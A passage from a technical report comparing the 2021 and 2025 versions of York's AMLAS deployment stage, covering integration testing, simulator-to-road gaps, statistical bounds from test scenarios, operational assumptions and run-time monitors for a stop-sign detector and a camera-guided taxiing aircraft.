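    - **G6.6:** The component passes the tests.
  - **G6.4:** A through-life assurance process will ensure that people or systems acceptably manage any broken assumptions during operation.

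The two versions use the same numbers for different claims. For example, G6.5 is about simulators in the 2021 version and about the adequacy of the tests in the 2025 version.

The 2025 pattern includes a platform validation report, the test plan and the test results as evidence. These make G6.2 and G6.3 easier to check than anything in the 2021 pattern. An assessor can read the plan, see which tests the team ran on which hardware, and compare the results with the expected outcomes. However, the list of inputs omits the ML safety requirements and the verification images, both of which the team needs to repeat the verification.

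G6.4 has no evidence item, only the assumptions log as context. In the accompanying text, Paterson and colleagues suggest using the log as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. A team can use the log to show that every logged assumption has a monitor, but not that the log is complete. If nobody thought about wet snow sticking to signs, it will be missing from the log and have no monitor.

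In the text surrounding the pattern, Paterson and colleagues ask for more than the claims do. They want *online* monitoring, which compares the component's performance in use with its safety requirements. If the component falls short, the wider system must be able to recover, such as by switching to another component or mode of operation. They also want *offline* monitoring of changes that could make the requirements themselves unsuitable. In their example, deployment of the prostate cancer system revealed hazardous conditions that its designers had not identified, so the team went back to the hazard analysis. Offline monitoring addresses the worry about A1.1 well, but only after deployment, whereas the 2021 scenario tests could expose a wrong requirement beforehand.

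### The two versions compared

| | 2021 guidance | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Integrate the model; test the integration; complete the argument | Capture deployment assumptions; validate the platform; test the integration; complete the argument |
| Inputs | Model, system safety requirements, system and environment descriptions, operational scenarios | Model, system and environment descriptions, platform specification |
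| Records | Erroneous behaviour log, integration test results | Assumptions log, platform validation report, integration test plan and results |
| Object of the tests | The system with the component in it | The component on its deployment platform |
| Standard for passing | The system safety requirements, in each scenario | Performance that still satisfies the allocated requirements |
| Differences in hardware or software | A check in the text, with no claim of its own | G6.2 |
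| Realism of simulators | G6.5 | No claim |
| Tolerance of wrong outputs | G6.6, G6.8 and G6.9 | No claim; the text requires recovery mechanisms |
| Broken assumptions | Part of G6.8 and G6.9 | G6.4 |
| Behaviour observed in operation | G6.7 | No separate claim; the text describes monitoring |

In the 2025 paper, AMLAS still uses operational scenarios in the Stage 2 simulation that validates the ML safety requirements. That simulation uses a hypothetical detector because the real one has not yet been trained, whereas the 2021 tests used the real detector, with its own pattern of mistakes.

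The two kinds of test detect different faults. Suppose quantisation cuts the detector's success rate from 97% to 94% of frames. The car still detects most signs in dozens of frames, so it probably stops in every scenario, and a team following the 2021 version could miss the fault. Repeating the verification on the car's hardware would reveal it, because 94% violates SR1.

Suppose the detector works perfectly, but the object database fills up at a crowded junction and discards the stop sign to make room for pedestrians. The 2025 tests check only the detector's output, so the detector passes. Testing a scenario with a crowded junction would reveal the fault, but only if the list of scenarios included one.

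A drop in processing speed is harder to detect. If the car's computer processes 10 frames per second instead of 30, the network still produces the same boxes for a stored test image, so the repeated verification gives the same score unless the team also measures the time. But in the scenario with the parked van, the sign appears at 60 metres and the car needs 55 metres to brake. The car covers the remaining five metres in 0.28 seconds, which is enough for eight frames at 30 frames per second but only two or three at 10. If the decision component waits for four detections before it brakes, the car with the slower computer stops beyond the line.

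Hawkins and colleagues warn about delays in the 2021 guidance and give worst-case execution time as an example of what to check in each scenario. A 2025 test plan could include the same check, but the worked example mentions only repeating the verification. A careful team would therefore carry out both the platform tests and the scenario tests, although neither version of Stage 6 explicitly requires both.

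### Which version York distributes

A company that wants to use AMLAS today will most likely get the 2021 version. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy offers the methodology on its website but does not list the 2025 paper there. Its *Download AMLAS* page has a single PDF and gives no version number or date. York does not appear to have issued a new edition of the guidance since Version 1 in February 2021, and the software tool on the same website dates from May 2022.

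The Centre's publicity also follows the older version. Its October 2025 factsheet still describes system-level testing, although the accepted manuscript of the paper that excludes it is dated June 2025. The 2025 version therefore looks like an academic journal account that has not yet replaced the working guidance. It is unclear whether York intends it to replace that guidance, since Paterson and colleagues do not present their deployment stage as a revision of an earlier one.

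As a result, a manufacturer that says it followed AMLAS Stage 6 might have driven a car through a hundred scenarios or repeated its image tests on a new processor, depending on the version. An assessor should ask which version the manufacturer used, especially when a safety case refers to claims by number.

### A clearer division of labour or a missing piece

The more charitable explanation of the change is that York now has guidance better suited to system-level testing. In 2021 it had no comparable guidance for whole autonomous systems, but it published the first version of SACE, which covers them, in July 2022. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, Richard Hawkins, first author of both documents, explains that SACE sits above AMLAS and that the component's safety case fits into the system's.

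The current edition of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. It covers verification of the system and its subsystems, including how well the tests cover the operating scenarios, and leaves machine-learning components to AMLAS. On this view, the 2021 version of AMLAS included work that belongs in SACE, because it called for the component's developers to test the whole car even though its scope was limited to the component.

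The narrower stage also has practical advantages. The people who train a detector often work for a supplier and may never have a complete car to test. Both versions of AMLAS apply to every update as well as to the first installation. A supplier that updates its network every month can repeat image tests far more easily than track tests. The people responsible for the car must still decide whether the updated car needs new system tests.

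The less charitable explanation is that the hardest part of the argument is now easier to overlook. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS needs other guidance alongside it, such as SACE or the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448. They also say that machine-learning developers tend to pay too little attention to safety as a property of the whole system. If they are right, those developers are the readers least likely to open a second document, and the 2025 version gives them less reason to think about the car than the 2021 version did.

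SACE also does not cover everything in the 2021 pattern. It deals with work before deployment and excludes the management of safety in operation, so G6.7, on the component's actual behaviour in use, has no obvious place in it. G6.7 has no obvious place in the 2025 pattern either. That pattern includes a claim, G6.4, that there is a process for handling broken assumptions, but it cites no evidence for this.

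For system testing, the charitable explanation is convincing. The dates fit, SACE covers the subject, and a test of the whole car belongs in the safety case for the whole car. A team that combines SACE with the 2021 guidance may repeat some of this testing, which wastes money but is not dangerous. Following the 2025 paper alone and accepting G6.1 as stated is dangerous.

Dropping the claims about tolerating errors is harder to defend. Errors can occur even when every assumption holds. For example, the detector may never find one particular sign, even in dry weather and good light with the right hardware. G6.8 and G6.9 covered this error in the 2021 version, but G6.4 in the 2025 version does not, because no assumption has failed. Online monitoring may not help either, since a detector can miss that sign in every frame and still average more than 95% over all signs.

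System engineers can design a car that copes with such errors only if they know what the errors look like. The erroneous behaviour log gave them this information from the people who know the detector, but the 2025 stage has no equivalent. The miss rates from verification cannot replace the log because they do not show which signs the detector never finds.

York could fix this without bringing system testing back into AMLAS. The team could keep the log and pass it to the engineers responsible for the car. The pattern could keep the claim that the system tolerates the component's errors, marked as undeveloped in GSN, so anyone reading the component's safety case would see that the claim still needed support from elsewhere.

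## Integration testing and what it can show

Both versions of Stage 6 call for integration testing, which can mean three different tests. Engineers can rerun the detector on stored images using the car's own computer. They can connect the detector to the live camera and the object database and check what passes between them. Or they can drive the whole car, real or simulated, through a set of scenarios.

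| Test | Claim it can support | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model on its target hardware | The converted network still meets SR1, SR2 and SR3 on stored images (G6.2 and G6.6 in the 2025 pattern) | Compression lowers the detection rate |
| Component in its pipeline | The car's real inputs and connections match what the developers assumed (G6.5 in the 2025 pattern) | The camera software sends colours in an unexpected order |
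| Whole system in scenarios | The car stops at stop signs in the listed scenarios (part of the case for G6.2 in the 2021 pattern) | The object database discards a sign at a crowded junction |

A safety case that cites "integration test results" should say which of these tests produced them.

### The detector on the car's computer

The first test matters because conversion to TensorFlow Lite changes the network. A common eight-bit scheme replaces each weight *w* with a whole number *q* from 0 to 255, such that

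*w* ≈ *s*(*q* − *z*)

where *s* is the step size and *z* is the whole number that represents zero. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, the step is 2/255, or about 0.008, and rounding shifts each weight by up to 0.004. One such shift is negligible, but a detector has millions of weights, and the errors pass from layer to layer. A sign that scored 0.52 for confidence may now score 0.48. If the car accepts only boxes above 0.50, it loses the sign.

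Signs closest to the threshold tend to be distant, foggy or partly hidden, so compression probably reduces detection most where the detector was already weak. A fall from 97% to 95.5% on 10,000 images is a net loss of 150 detections. If all 150 are signs more than 60 metres away, the car still meets SR1 but has less room to brake. The team should therefore run the original and compressed networks on the same images and list every sign that only one of them finds, with its distance and the weather.

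The team also needs enough test images to show that the rate exceeds 95%. If the converted network finds the sign in 95.5% of 1,000 independent images, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 94.4%. At the same success rate, the team would need nearly 5,000 images to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate exceeds 95%, and more if many of the images show the same sign. Paterson and colleagues present the conversion as a hypothetical example and do not measure the loss in accuracy, so the example doesn't show how much accuracy a real detector would lose.

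Repeating the verification on the car's computer also lets engineers measure timing. Latency is the delay between an event and the system's response, and worst-case execution time is the longest a program can take on given hardware. In the earlier scenario with the parked van, the car has 0.28 seconds between the sign's appearance and the last moment to brake. Collecting four frames takes about 0.13 seconds, which leaves about 0.15 seconds for everything else. A network that usually takes 0.04 seconds but takes 0.2 seconds when the processor overheats could pass every accuracy test and still make the car stop beyond the line.

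Measurement alone can't establish the worst-case execution time, because the longest time in a test may not be the longest possible. Many detectors also take longer on crowded images, where they have more overlapping boxes to compare, so a timing test should include busy junctions.

### The detector in its pipeline

Some faults arise only when two components are connected. If the detector works on an image 640 pixels wide and the object database expects positions in the original 1,920-pixel frame, a sign in the middle of the image will appear far to the left. Repeating the verification would not reveal this fault, because it compares the detector's boxes with labels on the same small image.

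In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) connected a pedestrian-warning system to a simulator that sent 25 messages a second. The receiving software could not keep up, and about one message in five was lost. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times and used the most common result, which was reasonable for comparing simulators. But a car has only one attempt at each junction, so its makers would have to fix such a fault or show that the car tolerates it.

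### Four ways to test the whole car

In *simulation*, software imitates the road, the sensors and the car. Engineers can repeat the parked-van scenario a thousand times without endangering anyone, but they learn nothing about effects that the simulator omits. Hawkins and colleagues give the examples of stray reflections in laser sensors and changes in friction as parts wear.

*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing connects real parts, such as the car's computer, to a simulated world. It can reveal timing faults that ordinary simulation misses. But if the images still come from a simulator, the test never exposes the detector to a dirty lens or low sun.

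In a *shadow deployment*, the new system processes images from real roads while a human driver or an older system controls the car. The team can check whether the detector found each sign at which the driver stopped. But the new system's decisions don't control the car, so the team can't observe how it would recover from braking late.

*Supervised trials* let the system act while a person stands ready to intervene, such as a test driver on a closed track. A driver who brakes early prevents an accident, but testers then don't learn whether the car would have stopped by itself. Rare events may never occur during a trial, and creating them on public roads, for example by hiding a stop sign at a junction, would endanger people.

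### Good predictions and bad driving

Rerunning stored images is an offline test, in which the network's output does not affect the next image. In an online test, the car acts on the output, and its movement changes what the camera sees. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of test for three networks that steer a car from camera images.

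Each of the three networks was tested both offline and online on 90 scenarios generated in PreScan, a commercial simulator. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and online if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The offline and online results differed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of scenarios for the three networks. In one scenario, the error was below one degree in every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres off centre because small errors accumulated.

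The networks drove poorly, failing online in 72 to 76 of the 90 scenarios, so these percentages would not apply to a competent system. A more informative result is that the offline test missed 150 of the 224 online failures. The researchers also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, under which offline results could replace online ones, but no rule they found predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy.

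Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, replicated an earlier version of this experiment and disputed its conclusion. They objected that averaging errors over a whole drive can hide a large one just before a crash. The "correct" steering angles also came from an autopilot that took a different path and so received different images. When they examined only the images just before each failure, with better-matched labels, offline and online results largely agreed.

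The objection is good, but it does not make offline testing a substitute for driving, because a team can pick out the images just before a failure only after an online test has produced the failure. The replication mainly shows that an average over a drive is a poor measure, for much the same reason that it is a poor idea to pool frames from all stop signs.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to plan the car's path, gives another reason why offline and online tests disagree. Offline tests score a system in situations that an expert driver got into, whereas online tests score it in situations that its own driving led to. This difference affects a stop-sign detector less than a steering network, because missing a sign in one frame doesn't push the car off course.

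A better offline measure can narrow the gap between offline and online results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for systems tested both ways. The distance between the planned path and the path the test treats as correct predicted the online score poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.36 over seven systems (−1 would be perfect). A score that penalises collisions and leaving the road had a correlation of 0.90 over eight systems, although its collision component alone reached only 0.45. For driving systems built on vision-language models, *DriveHierarchy* (2026) reports correlations between 0.42 and 0.66.

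Seven or eight systems are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The online score in Wang and colleagues' comparison also penalises slow driving, which they say is why one very cautious system dropped from third place offline to fifth online. A high correlation with that score is therefore weaker evidence about safety than it first appears.

### From the simulator to the road

Most online tests take place in simulators, which can be wrong in two ways. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use "false confidence" for cases where a car passes in simulation but would fail in reality, and "false alarm" for the reverse. False confidence can put a dangerous car on the road, and false alarms waste engineers' time. *SimFusion* (2026) describes a method that divides tests between a crude simulator and a detailed one, favouring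 the detailed one where the two are likely to disagree.

Borg and colleagues measured how often two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, disagree. They used a very simple scene, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search algorithm varied the speeds and the pedestrian's position and direction until it had found 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator. They counted a scenario as dangerous if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the warning system failed to detect the pedestrian. Then they ran each simulator's scenarios in the other.

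Of the 229 scenarios that were unsafe in PreScan, only 78 were still unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. Of the 236 that were unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, 212 were still unsafe in PreScan. A further 38 scenarios were safe in PreScan but unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, so a team that used only PreScan would have missed them. Many of the differences came from how the car and the pedestrian moved. In 106 scenarios that were unsafe in PreScan, the two no longer came dangerously close in Pro-SiVIC.

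This comparison cannot show which simulator is closer to reality. Using both may help. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) reports that two simulators together predicted failures better than either did alone, but those failures occurred in a third simulation, a digital twin of the vehicle.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a physical 1:16-scale car with its digital twin, using the same networks to drive both. The steering commands were statistically indistinguishable, but the paths were not always alike. Corrupted camera images caused more frequent and more severe failures on the physical car, whereas images designed to fool the network did more harm in simulation.

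Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to find the cause of such differences. They tested two driving systems in a small car on indoor tracks with obstacles. The modular system had separate parts for perception, planning and control, and it detected obstacles with a laser sensor. The end-to-end system was a single network that turned camera images into driving commands. The table gives the share of runs that failed.

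| System and track | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data | Real car, real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, difficult track | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, difficult track | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The modular system is the more similar of the two to York's stop-sign car, and it appeared flawless in simulation. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs, so perception had caused its earlier failures. This is a problem for assuring a detector by simulation, because the simulated sensor data were too clean to provoke the errors that caused those failures.

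The modular system failed only four times. If it were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, all four failures would still occur in the same setting about 8% of the time. The failure rates of a toy-sized car indoors are also weak evidence of those of a full-sized car on a road. The real-world runs did not test the timing of on-board hardware, because the driving software ran on a workstation instead of a computer in the car.

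The wider literature contains no general figure for how far to trust a simulator. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed, only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. A manufacturer therefore needs its own evidence for claim G6.5 in the 2021 pattern, that the simulations represent the real system well enough. The best evidence would come from running the same scenarios in simulation and on a test track, then counting how many the system passes only in simulation and how many it passes only on the track. The scenarios should include near misses, where a small error in the simulator can reverse the result.

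### What 300 passed scenarios are worth

Suppose the car completes 300 scenarios without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when *p* is 1%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After *n* scenarios without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

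One per cent is a high failure rate for stop signs. A car that passes 200 stop signs every 1,000 miles could miss two of them and still be within the bound. To support the earlier hypothetical limit of one missed sign in 20,000, the team would need about 60,000 approaches without a failure, or 300,000 miles of driving, and it might have to repeat this testing after a software update.

Even the 1% bound assumes that the scenarios are independent. If the team runs 30 variations at each of ten junctions, and success depends mainly on the junction, the team has closer to ten independent observations than 300, and the bound after ten is 26%.

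The bound also assumes that the team drew the scenarios at random from the approaches the car will meet in use. Engineers usually list the situations they can think of instead, so passing those scenarios puts no limit on how often the car will fail in a situation nobody thought of.

The scenarios in the studies above are better suited to finding faults than to estimating how often they occur. Ul Haq and colleagues described each scenario by 32 attributes, such as weather and road type, and chose 90 scenarios that together contained every possible pair of values. This is an efficient way to find faults, but it includes unusual conditions far more often than they occur on the road. It can also miss a fault that requires three conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet road and a damaged sign. Borg and colleagues deliberately searched for dangerous scenarios, so the 57% of their PreScan scenarios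 that were unsafe is not an accident rate.

Passing a scenario harder than ordinary driving can count for more, since a car that stops for a sign it first sees at 60 metres will probably stop for one it sees at 80. But scenarios that are hard for a person may not be hard for a network, which might cope with fog and fail because of a sticker. Teams also repair the car after a failure and rerun the list until everything passes, so a perfect final score is unsurprising. Keeping some scenarios from the developers, as AMLAS already does with verification images, would make the result more informative.

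An unrealistic simulator weakens the bound further. If only a share *d* of real failures also occur in simulation, 300 passes bound the real failure rate at about 1%/*d*. The bound is 2% if the simulator reproduces half the failures, and there is no bound if it reproduces none, as with the modular system on the difficult track. More simulated runs don't solve this, because they reduce random error but not modelling error.

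### Justifying the choice of scenarios

Hawkins and colleagues say that J6.1, the written rationale for the scenarios in the 2021 pattern, should explain how the team identified them so that they represent real situations of interest. To persuade a sceptical assessor, it would need to contain at least:

- a description of the driving the scenarios stand for, based on the ODD, with evidence of how common each condition is;
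- the source of each scenario, such as a random draw from driving records, the hazard analysis or a known detector error;
- the combinations of conditions that the scenarios cover, and the reasons for leaving out others;
- the criteria for passing, including limits on the detector's errors and delays as well as whether the car stopped;
- for simulated scenarios, a comparison with physical runs;
- an estimate of how much real driving the list fails to cover.

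Only the randomly drawn scenarios can support an estimate of the failure rate. The other scenarios are still worth running because they are more likely to expose faults that the team can fix.

The team can estimate the list's coverage with the same arithmetic as before. It draws 300 junction approaches at random from driving records and checks whether each fits a scenario type on the list. If they all do, the team can be 95% confident that the list omits less than about 1% of approaches. The omitted approaches could still account for most of the car's failures, because nobody designed the car to handle them.

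## Operational assumptions, expected errors and run-time monitoring

Suppose a team trained and verified York's stop-sign detector on daylight images. If the detector misses a sign at dusk, that affects the safety case differently from missing a sign in one daylight frame and finding it in the next.

Driving at dusk breaks an *operational assumption*, a condition on the environment, inputs or platform that the evidence about the model depends on. If the detector found signs in 97% of the verification frames, that figure applies only to daylight, and its rate in the dark is unknown. If 1% of driving happens in the dark, the overall rate is between about 96% and 97%, so it would meet the 95% minimum in SR1 even if the detector never found a sign in the dark.

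The single missed frame is an *expected error*, because the 97% figure already allows for three misses in every hundred frames. The evidence is still valid, and the remaining task is to show that the rest of the car copes with errors at that rate.

An assumption can fail even when the system is operating inside its operational design domain (ODD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from York, discusses a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's ODD and so breaks an assumption. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the ODD, but it breaks the assumption that the data cover the ODD. A sensor that checks the car's surroundings won't reveal this.

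### Recording assumptions and planning responses

In an example from the 2021 guidance, a pedestrian detector depends on daylight, so the car measures the light level and hands control back to a human driver if the level drops below a set value. Hawkins and colleagues also tell teams to trace each broken assumption to the hazards it could cause, because the right response depends on those hazards.

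The assumptions log that Paterson and colleagues introduced also covers the platform and the inputs. For the stop-sign car, it might contain these entries:

| Kind | Assumption | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The car uses the detector only in daylight | Light sensor | Hand over to the driver |
| Input distribution | Images in use resemble the verification images | Statistics for each image; people label a monthly sample | Slow down; collect new data and retest |
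| Sensor | The camera is clean and correctly aligned | Sharpness of the image; position of the bonnet in it | Clean the lens or disable the detector |
| Hardware | The computer processes 30 frames per second | Timer on every frame | Reduce speed |
| Libraries | The installed version is the one the team tested | Version check at start-up | Keep automated driving switched off |

An entry this short lacks the detail needed to build a monitor. For each condition, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, recommends specifying the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the rule for deciding that the assumption has failed, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the event.

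The deadline is easy to overlook. Suppose the car raises an alarm only after the light has stayed below the threshold for five seconds, so that a lorry's shadow doesn't trigger one, and the driver then needs ten seconds to take over. In those 15 seconds, a car at 40 miles per hour travels almost 270 metres, more than three times the distance at which SR1 requires it to start detecting a stop sign.

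This delay is harmless at dusk because the light fades over many minutes and the team can set the threshold well above the level at which the detector becomes unreliable. But when the car enters a tunnel, the light disappears in about a second, and no threshold on a light sensor gives the driver enough warning. The car would need a map of tunnels or a detector that also works in the dark.

### What monitors can observe

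A light sensor measures a condition directly. Many other monitors rely on the detector's own data.

An *input monitor* examines the image, for example by comparing its brightness with the range of brightness in the training images. It can detect a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs *p*(*x*) changes but the correct answer for a given input, *p*(*y*|*x*), does not. Using a model at night after training it on daytime images causes such a shift, because a stop sign looks different to the camera after dark but still means stop.

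An *output monitor* checks the detector's bounding boxes. It can flag a box that makes a stop sign as wide as the road, or one that disappears for a single frame. It can also use the detector's confidence score, although neural networks are often very confident when they are wrong.

An *internal-state monitor* examines the intermediate values that the network calculates. One design records the ranges of these values for correct detections during training, then flags any later detection whose values fall outside those ranges.

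A monitor that only checks detections cannot catch an object the detector misses, because there is no box to check. This is a serious limitation for the stop-sign car, whose worst error is to miss a sign completely.

The same problem affects online monitoring of the detector's performance. The car has no ground truth to compare detections against, so it can't count misses directly. If it first detects a sign at 40 metres, it can work out how many earlier frames should have shown that sign. But if it never detects the sign, the miss goes unrecorded unless a map or the driver's braking reveals it.

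In offline monitoring, people can label recorded images and measure the real miss rate. This is more accurate than online monitoring, but the result may arrive weeks after the journey. Online monitoring can protect the people in the car during the journey, while offline monitoring can show that the safety case needs correcting. Paterson and colleagues still list as an open question how to build monitoring that keeps the requirements and verification evidence valid throughout a system's life.

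### Missed failures and false alarms

Suppose the daylight assumption fails 1% of the time. The monitor detects 95% of that time, and it raises false alarms during 2% of the remaining time. In 10,000 minutes of driving, the result is:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption broken | 95 minutes | 5 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Assumption holds | 198 minutes | 9,702 minutes | 9,900 minutes |

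The car is unprotected for five minutes, or 0.05% of the time, which may be too long. If the detector misses half of all stop signs in the dark, and the car meets signs at a steady rate, it misses one sign in 4,000 because of undetected darkness alone. The earlier hypothetical limit was one in 20,000. To meet that limit, the monitor would have to detect 99% of the dark time, and this would leave no allowance for any other cause of missed signs.

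False alarms also outnumber true ones by about two to one, although the monitor is wrong only 2% of the time in daylight. The ratio gets worse as the assumption becomes more reliable. If the assumption failed 0.1% of the time, there would be about 21 minutes of false alarm for every minute of true alarm. A driver who has taken over for many false alarms will probably respond more slowly to a true one.

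A team therefore needs to specify both error rates. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing the requirement as a false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate, here 2% at 95%, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.)

### How well current monitors work

Published monitors for camera images fall well short of 2% at 95%. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three simple monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first used the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it was inside the permitted approach path. The second compared the image's brightness, colour saturation and two other properties with those of the training images. The third examined the network's internal values.

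The network made an error on about 20% of the 2,212 synthetic images in the test set. The percentages below follow from the published results.

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of images rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach path | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 11% | 18.1% |
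| All three | 48% | 41% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected images that the network had handled correctly, which made up 31% of the test set. In total, they rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the monitors together did only slightly better than chance. Only the monitor of internal values was much better than chance on its own. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with these monitors are not available often enough for safety-critical use.

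The comparison is unfair to the approach-path monitor, which is meant to detect broken assumptions rather than errors. An aircraft that leaves the approach path breaks an assumption even if the network still finds the runway. The monitor is right to reject the image because the safety case has no evidence for that situation. Hodge and colleagues similarly argue that an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily unsafe, but that the safety case can't guarantee safety for it, and they criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing. In the runway experiment, the network was wrong on 22% of images outside the approach path and 20% of those inside it, so knowing that the aircraft had left the path was almost useless for predicting errors.

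Dario and colleagues also corrupted the images with fog, blur, noise and extra brightness. In the thickest fog, the monitor of image properties caught 96% of the errors but rejected about 95% of the images, most of which the network had processed correctly. Since the ODD excluded fog, rejecting them was still the correct response to a broken assumption. The same monitor caught only 16% of the errors under medium frosted blur, so a team can't assume that a monitor that works in fog will also detect a dirty lens.

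A monitor can detect errors better if it is trained to recognise them. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict when a detector would miss a person. It compares the detector's internal values with a description of the same image from DINO, a large general-purpose vision network, and rejects the image when the two do not match. Because the monitor assesses the whole image, it can raise an alarm even when the detector has drawn no box.

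The detector found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs. With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, it found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. With each of three standard out-of-distribution methods in place of the monitor, it found only about 65%.

This is a large improvement, but the detector still missed 15% of the people in images the monitor had accepted. The monitor's advantage also shrank on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, the figure was 71.4%, compared with 67 to 68% for the three standard methods. On sketches, two of the standard methods did better. So a learned monitor may help least when an assumption has failed, which is a reason to keep the light sensor.

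### Assumptions that no sensor can check

A sceptic could object that teams monitor only what is easy to measure, and the runway experiment supports this. Its ODD had four conditions, including clear daylight and a fully visible runway, but the first monitor checked only the approach path because the data set had no records of weather or lighting. The stop-sign car has similar difficulties with wet snow stuck to signs or a new sign design that a town introduces without notice.

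When nobody can observe whether an assumption holds, the usual response is to replace it with a stricter one that the car can check. For example, the car could hand over to the driver whenever snow is falling and the temperature is near freezing, whether or not the signs are covered. The makers could also limit the car to roads that a survey vehicle has visited in the past month, which it can check against a map. These restrictions make the car less useful, as Hodge and colleagues acknowledge.

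If there is no such replacement, the safety case should treat the assumption as unmonitored. An unmonitored assumption that fails 0.1% of the time leaves the car unprotected for twice as long as the daylight assumption in the earlier example, which fails ten times as often but is monitored.

The reply works for snow because someone anticipated it. In conditions nobody has listed, the car has to rely on general input monitors, whose performance varies widely, and on offline checks after the event.

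### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Monitoring can also cover the whole system. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes an online monitor for a pilotless aircraft that follows the painted centreline of a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line, and a conventional controller steers. The aircraft should stay within two metres of the line.

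The monitor calculates the probability that the aircraft is taxiing safely from the current image, the network's estimates, the aircraft's recent movement and any warning that the image looks unusual. It also predicts the aircraft's position up to two seconds ahead. If the probability of being more than two metres off the line reaches 30%, the monitor stops classifying the aircraft as taxiing safely. The engineers chose 30% by judgement, as a compromise between the risk of leaving the runway and stopping too often. The system uses the probabilities to command the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop.

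Asaadi and colleagues tested the monitor in a flight simulator. In the most revealing test, a network trained on clear mornings and afternoons was run under an overcast sky at 12:15. When the aircraft was more than two metres off the line, the network's own estimate showed this in only 1% of cases, while the monitor detected it in 99%. But the monitor also wrongly flagged 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit.

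The network also performed badly in clear weather at 11:45, when it recognised 20% of the deviations and the monitor recognised 80%. The network's training seemed to cover those conditions, so a check on weather and time of day would probably have raised no alarm. Monitoring the aircraft's position was therefore more useful than monitoring the assumptions alone. These are simulated results for one runway task, but they are much more encouraging than those from the landing images. One likely reason is that this monitor uses the aircraft's movement over time, whereas the landing-image monitors judged each image separately.

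Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, add a slower kind of monitoring for the same application. They want to detect *practical drift*, in which an operator gradually relaxes safeguards to save time, and the lack of accidents makes this look harmless. Their method updates the estimated risk between journeys, so it is closer to offline monitoring than to the online monitoring for which Paterson and colleagues cite the paper.

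The method starts from the safeguards that stand between a cause and an accident. One of them disengages the neural network when it loses track of the aircraft's position. If this safeguard worked in *s* of *t* tests before deployment and then in *y* of *n* uses, the updated estimate of its reliability is

(*s* + *y*) / (*t* + *n*)

In Denney and Pai's example, the safeguard works in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. The operator then lets the aircraft drift further before the safeguard acts, so that aircraft clear the runway sooner. In the next ten taxi runs, the safeguard fails to meet its original requirement four times, which lowers its estimated success rate to 30/42, or 71.4%.

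The same four failures raise the estimated frequency of obscured runway markings from 5% to 6.7%. Together, the two changes raise the chance of leaving the side of the runway from about 1 in 62,500 to about 1 in 42,000, a factor of 1.49. The risk stays in the same category on the standard five-by-five risk matrix, so a team that looked only at the matrix would miss the increase. When the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the risk rises to about 1 in 4,200 and no longer meets the safety target, even though no aircraft has left the runway.

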